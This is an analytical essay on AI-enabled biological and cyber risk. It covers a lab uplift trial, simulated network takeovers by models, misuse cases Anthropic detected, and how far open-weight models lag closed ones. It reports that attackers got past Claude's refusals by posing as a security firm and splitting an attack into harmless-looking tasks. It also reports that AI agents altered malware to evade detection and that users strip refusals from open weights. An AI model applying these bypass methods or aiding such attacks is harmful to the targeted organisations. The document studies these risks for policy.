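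The closed models in that test often refused to take part, or filters stopped them, so their results reflect both what the models can do and what their safeguards allow. To measure what an attacker could do after getting round the safeguards, a developer has to switch them off for the test.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The best evidence on physical work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026). They recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus, in this case a harmless one, from a known genetic sequence.

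Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using language models. In the laboratory, they received goals but no instructions and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

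The main measure, registered in advance, was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent) did so, so the models made no detectable difference. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The biggest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without. This gap was statistically significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

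Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 (AI makes success less likely) to 2.62. This estimate deserves less weight than the main result because they chose the analysis after seeing the results, but it uses far more of the data.

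The pooled estimate of the gain for the whole sequence is 1.3-fold, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This is lower than Sandberg and Nelson's chain of steps suggests, since a 1.4-fold gain on each of three independent tasks would nearly triple the chance of completing all three. The estimate is possibly low because the few people able to finish the sequence would have done well anyway, but the interval is too wide to show whether small gains multiply.

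The trial provides stronger evidence against a large absolute gain from AI than against a large relative one. The researchers had assumed that 18.8 per cent of participants would succeed without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. So few succeeded that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and it could easily have missed a large relative gain. Because success was so rare, however, even doubling the odds would have added few successes. The 95 per cent interval for the difference between the groups, calculated from the raw counts, runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to about 7 points better. Mid-2025 models therefore probably did not give beginners like these the 10-point gain that Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, assumes for his future system.

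His test uses a different virus, science graduates and three months instead of two, so the comparison is rough. The trial was also easier than a real attempt because participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or use the product of one task in the next.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result. They predicted success rates of about 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. Both figures were too high, and the uplift they predicted did not appear. According to METR, the result led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat. It is also a reason to be a little sceptical of Righetti's figures, since he took several of his inputs from forecasts of this kind.

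### Why models can beat virologists and still not help beginners much

Joe Torres, another of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models often produced "answers that looked plausible but were wrong". An expert might notice errors that a beginner has no way to detect. In the DNA task, participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but their requests were no more likely to be correct.

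Another possible reason is that participants did not use the models as effectively as they could have. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model diagnose it. But participants who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more successful at growing cells, which weakens this explanation. If ineffective use was the problem, participants needed more skill with the models, and more time with them would not have been enough.

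Some of the work is also hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The AI group's confidence in the models fell between week two and week eight, while the group without access became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

If the main problem in the trial was the models' mistakes, newer models, which make fewer, will help beginners more. If beginners struggled because they could not recognise the mistakes, people with some training may gain more than the trial suggests, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that they probably do. Hong and colleagues found no sign that biology experience changed the effect of AI, but nearly all their participants were beginners, so they could hardly have detected a difference. If the main problem was the manual work, even a much better chatbot would add little until it could watch people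 work or control laboratory equipment.

No published laboratory trial appears to have used 2026 models or tested trained biologists, partly because such trials are slow and expensive. According to METR, the earlier trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, during which developers launched four new frontier models. Laboratory evidence will therefore usually be about models that are no longer the best.

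### What Anthropic says about its newer models

For recent models, then, the public depends largely on developers' own statements. Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that the company can no longer give this assurance for its current models. In the June 2026 system card reporting its safety tests of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

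The same document says that Mythos 5 had not crossed Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In its risk reports, Anthropic treats making known weapons and making novel ones as separate threats. The first comes mainly from the many people who lack the skill to reproduce a known weapon without help, and the second from the few experts whom a model could help invent a worse one. A model could speed up an expert's research but be of little use to a beginner who can't keep cells alive.

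Anthropic's warning and the laboratory trial are compatible, because they concern different people and models a year apart. But the trial's method is public and anyone can dispute it, while outsiders cannot fully check Anthropic's judgement of what a well-resourced attacker would gain.

### A simulated attack on a company

In cybersecurity, testers can let a model carry out the whole attack, because breaking into practice computers harms nobody. The AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never reached the end. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to take over the network, succeeding in three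 of ten attempts.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra was succeeding every time in the Institute's test on a simulated company network.

Success rates can rise this fast because a model must complete every step to finish the attack. If all 32 steps were independent and equally difficult, finishing three times in ten would require a 96.3 per cent chance of success at each step, and finishing six times in ten would require 98.4 per cent. An improvement of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the number of completed attacks. Real steps vary in difficulty, but for the same reason, a model that always fails near the end may be only slightly worse than one that often succeeds.

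The simulation is easier than a real attack. The model starts with access to the network, which a real attacker has to gain first. Nobody is watching, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. On a defended network, a single careless step could get an attacker shut out. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks, but says it cannot tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

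The test also doesn't measure uplift directly, because it has no group of people working without the model. The model saves time for an expert who could have done the job in 20 hours, but it gives a new ability to people who could never have done it, and there are far more of them.

A data theft is also much less serious than an engineered catastrophe. The Institute's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", comes closer because it includes equipment that controls industrial processes. The first version of Mythos Preview got no further than the office computers it had to get through first, but the later one completed the simulation in three of ten attempts. The result shows that unfamiliarity alone does not stop these models from attacking industrial equipment, but it does not show that a model could bring down a power station, because this network was undefended too.

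### Misuse that Anthropic caught

Records of misuse involve real victims and defences. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had Claude attack about thirty organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The operators got past its refusals by pretending to work for a security company and dividing the attack into harmless-looking tasks. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

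Ten months later, Anthropic reported that every class of attacker it investigated now worked this way, including criminals and individuals. In one case, which it links to Russian espionage, the operators targeted more than 20 organisations. When security products detected their malware, AI agents altered it until it escaped detection. This case provides some evidence about defended systems, which the simulations do not. In a separate study of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity, Anthropic found attackers using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations.

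Neither study has a control group. A state intelligence service can break into ministries without Claude, and Anthropic itself judged how much faster or more often it did so with Claude. The cases Anthropic describes are mostly theft, spying and extortion. In one, criminals who had broken into an energy company claimed they could control the current in customers' electric-car chargers. That would be a step towards disrupting a vital system, but nobody has shown that they could do it on a large scale.

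The biological cases are harder to interpret. Anthropic describes five in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons, but it does not claim that any of them intended harm. The same experiments can also serve vaccine research. A 30-day search of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

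The safeguards worked where Anthropic had designed them to, blocking requests about making one virus more dangerous. They also stopped another researcher from using the stronger models for similar work. That researcher exchanged thousands of messages with the weakest models instead, and Anthropic believes this help was mostly clerical. But the safeguards let Opus 5 draft a whole grant application on how certain viruses evade the immune system, because the project aimed to weaken a virus. They also let through most of two projects on toxins. Anthropic had built the safeguards mainly to keep beginners away from known weapons, and these users were experts working on something new.

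Detection was less successful at keeping people out. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind one platform that resold access to Claude, the operator was back within days. Some of the platform's customers continued to reach Claude through partners, under terms that didn't allow Anthropic to keep any data. The platform also began using more permissive models for questions that Claude would refuse. For those questions, Claude's safeguards reduced what users could do only to the extent that the other models were less capable than Claude. In a criminal case, attackers spent about three weeks using a stolen access key that made them look like a legitimate customer.

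A closed service at least let Anthropic trace the network of accounts and warn other companies. The record contains only the people Anthropic caught, so five published cases could mean that such use is rare or that most of it goes unnoticed.

The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) quotes Weber, a former US defence official, calling for such models to be open only to trusted researchers. Anthropic has reached a similar conclusion about advanced biology. But the users behind the blocked efforts were already researchers, some with state support, and a vetting programme that checked only qualifications might have approved them.

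### Using these results in a decision about access

The laboratory trial's null result is a good reason to think that public access to mid-2025 models, even without safety filters, gave most beginners little help with making a virus. It is much weaker evidence about a model released in late 2026, or about a team of trained biologists using an older one. Before relying on such a trial, a developer should ask how large an effect it could have missed, and whether most of the added risk would come from people like its participants.

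METR proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year and relying on quicker tests in between. A developer that hosts its model can do this if it accepts a few months of higher risk, because it can strengthen the safeguards when a trial finds more uplift than expected. This doesn't work for open weights, which can't be withdrawn once published, so a developer that plans to publish them needs to run the trial first and should test the model with its refusals removed.

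A benchmark is saturated when models score so well that it no longer distinguishes between them. AISI's shorter cybersecurity tasks have reached this point. Mythos Preview completed the six longest every time, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process, so the tasks cannot show how much harder a job it could do. Low scores on such tests were reassuring, because a model that cannot answer a virologist's questions is unlikely to teach anyone virology. High scores remove that reassurance, but they don't show that a model is dangerous, as the trial's beginners found, so a benchmark score alone doesn't justify restricting a model permanently. The sensible response is to use a harder test and keep the stronger safeguards until the results arrive.

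A developer's assessment of its own model draws on things that outsiders rarely see, such as tests with the safeguards off and records of what customers do. But the developer also wants to sell the model, so outside review helps. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's argument that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low, and found that the report did not adequately support it. This finding does not carry over to Anthropic's claims about biology or hacking, but it is also no reason to assume that those claims are better supported.

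Admissions that make a company look bad, such as Anthropic's account of a banned operator returning within days, are easier to believe. Anthropic's warnings about its own models are harder to judge. They might drive customers away, but they also advertise how capable the models are and support the case for the vetted access it already sells.

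## Checking what attackers can already obtain

A model's uplift falls whenever somebody publishes a better alternative. An attacker whom Anthropic or OpenAI turns away can download an open-weight model instead. Turning the attacker away achieves very little if the downloaded model is just as good, but it may prevent an attack if that model is much worse.

Restricting one model therefore lowers the risk only to the extent that the model offers help attackers cannot get elsewhere. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) made this marginal risk argument early and carefully. It responded to studies warning, for example, that open language models could produce accurate information about viruses that could cause pandemics. The same information was already on the internet, so the warning did not show that open models had increased the risk.

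Kapoor and colleagues ask anyone who claims that open weights are dangerous to do six things: name the attacker and the attack, say how large the risk already is, describe existing defences, give evidence of the risk that open models add, consider how easily the defences could adapt, and state the assumptions behind all of this. They checked seven published studies of misuse and found that six had left at least one of these incomplete. The method can also support the case against openness. They judged that open image models had added considerably to the problem of faked sexual pictures of real people, because amateurs could now make them easily.

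For cybersecurity they judged the marginal risk to be low. They looked at the automated search for software flaws, where attackers already had good tools, and knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models for it successfully. They stated the assumptions behind this judgement, including that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Their judgement now looks out of date. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. The method is still useful, because listing the assumptions lets people see when one of them fails.

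Kapoor and colleagues also warn against assuming that a closed model is safe. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker can therefore use the best open-weight model or whatever a jailbreak can extract from a hosted one, whichever is more helpful, so restricting a third model matters only if it is better than both.

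### Small steps that add up

The standard objection to the marginal risk argument is that small increases accumulate, as in the earlier example of ten releases. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. Between May 2025 and April 2026, for example, five open-weight models in its table scored 142.2, 145.8, 146.5, 148.2 and 151.6. No step was larger than 3.6 points, and the uncertainty ranges of neighbouring scores overlap. Each developer after the first could have said truthfully that its model was hardly better than one already online. But the scores rose 9.4 points over the whole series, more than the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and the ranges of the first and last models do not overlap.

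*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers periodically check whether the cumulative trend has changed which releases are acceptable. Developers could easily do this by comparing each new model with what was available on a fixed date, as well as with its predecessor.

The objection is correct, but it is hard for a single developer to act on. When the developer of the fifth model decides whether to release it, the first four are already online, and withholding the fifth will not remove them. The fifth release adds little by itself, and the large change comes from all the releases together, which no single developer controls. Accumulation is therefore a better argument for a rule that binds all developers than for restraint by one of them. Much of the 2026 dispute over open weights is about such a rule.

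### How far behind open-weight models are

How much a restriction achieves depends on the open-weight lag, the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI has measured this lag, and so have two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026).

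| Who measured it, and when | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability, on average | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, on average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General capability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Single cybersecurity skills | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks, for GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
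| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity capability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months in 2026, so the gap had narrowed. Epoch AI's later figure does not show that it has widened again, because the two organisations use different tests. AISI also warns that its results cover only cybersecurity and do not support conclusions about other capabilities. This matters a lot for biology, where nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate of the lag.

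The general figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. It finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If this applied fully to Epoch AI's average of four months, the gap would be nearly eight months. According to the post, private tests may also overstate the gap, because the people running them often use outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting can make a model look worse than it is.

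Any single figure also hides large differences between capabilities, as tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 show. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Two government bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it together between those dates. It reached step 17 on average in the 32-step simulated company network described earlier, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models, and took over the whole network in one of ten attempts (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

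Measured by average progress, Kimi K3 was about level with Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released five months earlier. Measured by whether a model can take over the network at all, it was only about three months behind Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to do so. But in another test, where models had to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target in 41 tries, while the best models did so about 20 times. A developer deciding whether to restrict a model should therefore look at the lag on the specific capability it is worried about, because an average could be wrong by many months.

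The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training on another model's answers, may explain the gap. This is plausible because a developer can collect millions of a closed model's answers to ordinary questions, but fewer containing attack code, since hosted services block many requests for it. If so, safeguards on hosted models slow the spread of dangerous skills to open models as well as stopping individual users.

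The lag may also grow after a sudden advance. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cybersecurity in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and says its lag figures do not predict whether open models will make the same jumps. If the lag had stayed at 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November. GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI ranked as the best open-weight model for cybersecurity in October, does not seem to have done so. Z.ai announced it in August, so a lag of six or seven months would put it level with the leading models of January or February, before Mythos Preview.

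### Why safeguards on open weights do not bind

Open-weight models can also be more helpful to an attacker than their capability suggests, because they refuse less. The Next Web reports a test in which the non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks that could serve either medicine or weapons. The model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in ability, and it refused none of the tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. UK AISI and CAISI also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks.

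Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.2 to refuse more requests, but this would have made little difference to a determined attacker, because users can remove built-in refusals. Hugging Face hosts thousands of "abliterated" models, which have been modified in this way. Filters and monitoring are separate programs that the developer runs around a hosted model, so anyone running the weights on their own machine can leave them out. CAISI found GLM-5.2 harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, but notes that people who host the model themselves can still bypass its safeguards.

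Most attackers don't need the skill to remove a model's safeguards themselves. Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse a model into four groups, from ordinary users to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's own. They point out that one capable team can remove the safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users then download. The protection therefore depends on how hard the safeguards are to remove for the most skilled person willing to do it and share the result. Built-in safeguards are still worth including because they prevent accidents and put off casual users, but these benefits are weak evidence that a release is safe.

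A published model can also become more capable after its release. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and says that every gain came from additional training. Z.ai has unusual expertise, but others with enough money and skill could have started from GLM-5.2's weights. Testing an open-weight model on its release day may therefore underestimate what people will eventually do with it.

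The best precaution is for the developer to train the model for misuse before an attacker does and measure the result, but few developers do this. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, propose four evaluation practices suited to open weights. They found that one of 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 met all four, and most met none.

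### Open-weight models and biology

OpenAI ran a worst-case test before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Its researchers adapted the model for misuse in biology and hacking, then compared it with other open and closed models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and fixing failed experiments. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and the best models were within five points of a human expert's estimated score. OpenAI concluded in its report that publishing the weights could add to what people were able to do in biology, but it published them anyway.

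The marginal risk argument for that decision is that the other open models had similar scores. The objection is that each developer could have made the same argument by pointing to the others.

In 2026 a team at RAND, an American research organisation, tested several newer open-weight models. Steph Guerra, who leads its work on AI and biotechnology, says their capabilities were quite comparable to those of frontier models and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She does not conclude that an attack has become easy, because getting information from a model is one small step and an attacker still has to obtain materials, make and test the agent, and release it.

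These results suggest that open-weight models are closer to the frontier in biology than in hacking, at least on written questions. This may be partly because the benchmarks are nearly saturated. But restricting the newest closed model would probably take little help away from a beginner who wants a chatbot to explain laboratory methods, because an open model gives similar answers.

How much those answers help is a separate question. In the Boston laboratory trial, beginners got no detectable benefit from the leading closed models of mid-2025 with their safety filters off. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores higher on Epoch AI's index than the closed models available when the trial began. The trial is therefore some evidence that beginners would also have gained little from an open-weight model of early 2026, though such a model may have improved more in the skills that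 matter than its overall score shows. Trained biologists may gain more, so the capabilities most worth restricting in biology are probably those that help experts do new research. Nobody has published a measure of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in those capabilities.

### Training data and resistance to alteration

If safeguards come off after release, a developer could filter the training data to try to make a model that never had the dangerous knowledge. Bengio and colleagues cite a tenfold advantage for filtering over later defences. Filtering may also do little harm to the model's other abilities, since Tse and colleagues report that recent studies found no loss of performance on unrelated tasks.

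The alternative is to train an ordinary model and then make it resist alteration. Researchers measure this resistance by counting how many steps of further training, each a small adjustment to the weights, it takes to bring back the dangerous capability. According to the forum post *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, refusals last only a few steps, while TAR, a method built for this purpose, lasts hundreds. Even hundreds of steps are far less work than training a model from scratch. The post also notes that a good AI agent can do much of the engineering for an attacker, so these methods mainly raise the attacker's costs.

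Unlearning, which tries to delete particular knowledge from a finished model, has done worse than its early results suggested. Tse and colleagues report that it tends to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and that researchers have undone leading methods with very little extra training. Tests of these methods can also make a safeguard look more durable than it is. Another idea is to confine dangerous abilities to a separate part of the model during training and leave that part out of the release, but researchers have so far shown this working only at small scale. Guerra says it is unclear whether anyone will ever build safeguards that truly resist tampering.

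A model can still use a document that describes something filtered out of its training data, so an attacker who finds the right papers can give them to the model. Filtering therefore protects better against beginners, who may not know which papers to look for, than against experts. Researchers also don't yet know which training documents produce which abilities, so a developer may remove too little or too much.

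Nobody appears to have measured how well filtering works in biology compared with cybersecurity, but there are good reasons to expect it to work better in biology. The most dangerous biological knowledge concerns a limited number of agents and techniques, and most customers don't need it. Virologists do, but they could use a hosted model with vetted access. In cybersecurity, a programmer needs nearly the same understanding to find and repair a flaw as an attacker needs to exploit it. A developer that removed everything useful to hackers would therefore have a model that was bad at programming, which is what many customers pay for.

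Z.ai's experience supports this. In the title of its announcement, Z.ai describes GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities as "emergent", meaning that they appeared as the model got better at coding. A model can also practise hacking on a computer by running an attack and seeing at once whether it worked. It can't check an idea about a virus without a laboratory, so in biology it depends much more on what other people have written.

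A company that wants to publish weights can therefore take a reasonable approach to biology. It can filter the training data, try hard to retrain the dangerous capability into the model, and publish if that capability stays low. It has no equally good option for cybersecurity, where it can delay the release to give defenders time to prepare, or keep the weights closed.

### One release is enough

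Filtering by one developer does little if another publishes an unfiltered model that is just as good. The same goes for keeping weights closed. Suppose $n$ developers can each build a model with some dangerous capability, and each publishes it with probability $q$, independently of the others. Restriction fails if at least one of them publishes, which has probability

$1-(1-q)^n$

If $q$ is 10 per cent and there are three developers, restriction fails 27 per cent of the time. With ten developers it fails about 65 per cent of the time, even though each would very probably hold back. To keep the chance of failure below 10 per cent with ten developers, $q$ would have to be about 1 per cent.

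Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, and it can happen even when nobody is reckless. Suppose that publishing a model would do more harm than good, and that ten well-meaning developers each estimate the effect. Their estimates will differ, and some will be too favourable. If even one developer wrongly concludes that publishing is safe and publishes the model, everyone gets it, so the most optimistic developer decides for all ten. The other nine cannot correct the error by holding back, because a published model cannot be recalled.

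Real developers read the same safety research and watch their competitors, so they are more likely to all publish or all hold back. In the extreme case where they always reach the same decision, ten developers fail only 10 per cent of the time, the same as one. This is a practical reason for developers to share their test results before deciding, since shared evidence should bring their estimates closer together. But sharing can also lead them all to make the same mistake.

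Developers sometimes argue that holding back is pointless because someone else will publish anyway, but this argument is strong only when another release is nearly certain and will happen soon. In the example with ten developers, the chance that at least one of the other nine publishes is 61 per cent. A developer that publishes raises the chance that the capability spreads from 61 to 100 per cent. This effect is smaller than if it were the only developer, but still large. Publishing probably also makes the capability spread sooner.

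A promise never to publish is also worth more when there are fewer developers. With ten developers, one such promise lowers the chance of failure from 65 to 61 per cent, while with two it lowers the chance from 19 to 10 per cent. Restraint is therefore worth much more from a company that is well ahead of the others, or one of very few at the frontier, than from a company with many close competitors.

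Events in 2026 suggest that $q$ is well below 1 even for companies with a tradition of openness. Alibaba did not publish the weights of Qwen4-Max. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web. But Tse and colleagues report that for GLM-5.3 Z.ai, citing the risk of misuse, first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then widened hosted access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety tests. Three of the report's eight contributors work at Z.ai, so this account is partly the company's own. Still, the open release of Kimi K3 in July was enough by itself to give anyone who could run it a more capable hacking model than GLM-5.2.

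### What restriction buys

Restricting a capable closed model currently keeps its cybersecurity abilities from the public for roughly four to seven months, according to published figures. Nobody knows how long the delay is for biology. A developer can estimate roughly what a delay is worth.

Suppose that, as public AI improves, the yearly risk of an engineered catastrophe rises from $r_0$ to $r_1$ and then stays there. Restriction with a lag of $L$ years means that every stage of this rise happens $L$ years later. On a graph, the whole curve moves to the right by $L$, and the risk avoided is the area between the old curve and the new one. However steep the rise, each horizontal slice of that area has width $L$, so the total is

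$L\,(r_1 - r_0)$

In the rough calculation from Righetti's figures, AI help for everyone added about 0.97 percentage points to the yearly risk of an epidemic. If open models lagged by four months in biology, restriction would avoid about 0.32 percentage points of risk in total. With his figure of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, that is about 8,000 expected deaths avoided, which is easily worth some inconvenience to customers. But once the open models caught up, the full 0.97 points would apply every year. Most of the benefit therefore depends on whether people use the delay to bring $r_1$ down, for example by fixing software or preparing for an outbreak.

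Better protection against distillation could lengthen the delay if copying is a large part of how open developers keep up. Staged release by the open developers themselves, as with GLM-5.3, could also lengthen it. In biology, filtering training data could extend the delay by years if all the leading open developers did it. Wider sharing of training methods would shorten the delay, and so would more work like Z.ai's on models that are already public.

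Cost also affects how soon attackers can use an open model after its release. According to AISI, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. The cheapest model was also by far the least capable of these, so the saving is smaller than it looks. Repeated attempts won't get a model past a step it cannot do. But if a model succeeds one time in ten, as Kimi K3 did, an attacker who can afford twenty independent attempts has an 88 per cent chance of at least one success. On a real network, failed attempts might alert the defenders, so low prices are more useful for work that an attacker can do in private, such as developing an exploit.

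Hardware provides some protection for now. Tse and colleagues note that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk from these models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. Other attackers can rent the computing power, but the provider might notice what they are doing or cut them off. However, in August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. A person can then run a model that capable at home, where no company can see how it is used.

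## Weighing what defenders gain in cybersecurity

The few months gained by restricting access are most valuable if defenders use them to make attacks harder. In cybersecurity, this mainly means finding and repairing software flaws before attackers find them. A better AI model helps both sides find flaws faster. Which side gains more depends partly on who gets the model first, but mostly on what happens to a flaw after a defender finds it.

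### How a better search can help either side

A zero-day is a flaw that an attacker knows about and the software's makers do not, so no fix exists. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, worked out how the number of zero-days changes when both sides search harder. Imagine a program with $N$ flaws. Attackers search with effort $A$ and defenders with effort $D$, in units chosen so that one unit finds one flaw on average. "Defenders" here means everyone who would want the flaw fixed, taken together. The number of zero-days that attackers can expect to hold is

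$\min(N,A)\times\frac{N-\min(N,D)}{N}$

Here $\min(N,A)$ is the number of flaws the attackers find, which cannot exceed $N$, and the fraction is the share of all flaws that the defenders missed.

If both sides put in the same effort $E$, up to $N$, the formula becomes $E - E^2/N$. Attackers find $E$ flaws, and defenders have also found $E^2/N$ of those. When effort is low, the two sides rarely find the same flaw, so attackers can use nearly everything they find. But the overlap grows with the square of the effort and eventually catches up. The number of usable flaws peaks when each side finds half of them, and it falls to zero when both sides find them all. With ten flaws, the results are:

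| Attackers' effort | Defenders' effort | Usable flaws expected | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 98% | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% | 10% |
| 8 | 8 | 1.6 | 98% | 0% |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 8 | 0.4 | 38% | 0% |

The formula alone gives the expected numbers. Calculating the chances also requires assuming that each side finds flaws at random and that the number it finds exactly equals its effort.

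A better tool for everyone can therefore raise or lower the risk. If both sides go from finding 2 flaws to finding 5, attackers gain about one usable flaw, but if both go from 5 to 8, attackers lose about one. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous, but expect it to favour defenders in the long run if the tools can find most flaws faster than programmers add new ones.

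Defenders do much better if they get the tool first. Attackers can expect 0.4 usable flaws when defenders search with effort 8 and attackers are still at 2, but 6.4 when those efforts are reversed. This is the argument for differential access, which means giving defenders a capability earlier, or in a stronger form, than attackers get it.

A head start matters even more against an attacker who needs only one way in. If both sides find eight of the ten flaws, attackers still have a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one that defenders missed. If both find nine, the chance is still 90 per cent. But serious attacks often need several flaws. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz, used four Windows zero-days. An attacker who needs four has a 10 per cent chance of finding enough that defenders missed when both sides find half of the ten flaws, and no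 chance when both find eight. This protection applies only to programs with few flaws of the right kind. If there were 1,000 and both sides found 800, the attacker would have about 160 that defenders missed.

Garfinkel and Dafoe state three simplifying assumptions: attackers and defenders find flaws independently, nobody adds new flaws during the period, and discoveries rise in proportion to effort until no flaws are left to find. They also assume, without listing it, that defenders fix every flaw as soon as they find it, since their formula treats a flaw as harmless once a defender has discovered it. The best available test of this assumption is a programme that Anthropic began in April 2026.

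### What Project Glasswing found, and how much got fixed

Project Glasswing gives Claude Mythos Preview to organisations whose software many other people rely on, so they can search their own code for flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in roughly the first month. Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

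Even so, Mozilla had not come close to finding every flaw. Months after those 271 fixes, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find the 81 high-severity Firefox flaws. Some may be in newer code, but it seems likely that a stronger model also finds flaws that a weaker one cannot. In that case $N$ grows with each generation of models, and defenders who have found nearly everything they can with today's tools will have to start again with the next generation.

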